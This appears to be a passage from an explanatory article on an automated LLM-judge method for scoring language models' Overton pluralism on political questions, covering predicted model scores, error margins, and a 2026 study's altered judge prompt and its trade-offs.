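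The researchers recommend using the automated version as a first filter to choose a few promising models for a full human study. In their results, the predicted top four models included three of the true top four, compared with an average of two for a random choice. The predicted top two included one of the true top two.

They also used it to score three newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 received 0.348, GPT-5.1 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, the lowest of all 11 models. For the eight models with human ratings, the predicted scores were off by about 0.05 on average. That is larger than the gap between Grok 4 and GPT-5.1, so their order is unreliable, but Gemini 3 Pro's low score is somewhat more credible.

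The method can score new models only on questions already in the benchmark. For any other question, people would first have to write their views, rate several answers and vote, which accounts for most of the expense the automation is meant to avoid.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used an altered version of the judge prompt to test models they had trained to include more perspectives. They note that under the original prompt, the judge decides whether one person would feel represented by the whole answer, which often favors answers that take a single side. Under their prompt, the judge decides whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. This is closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, but the judge's decisions no longer predict the ratings people gave.

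Across all 60 questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 when told to analyze each topic from several perspectives. Fu and colleagues' trained version of the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.428, while the original Qwen3-8B scored 0.337 when told to cover several perspectives. These scores can't be compared with the human average of 0.39, because the judge and the definition of representation are different. GPT-5.4's instruction may also have limited its score, because it specified historical, technical, ethical and economic perspectives, and an answer can include all of these while supporting only one side.

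Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably also makes larger errors than the original judge, because the published prompt gives it a person's written view but none of their other ratings. In the original study's pilot test on 250 ratings, leaving out the other ratings raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error from 0.64 to 0.94 points.
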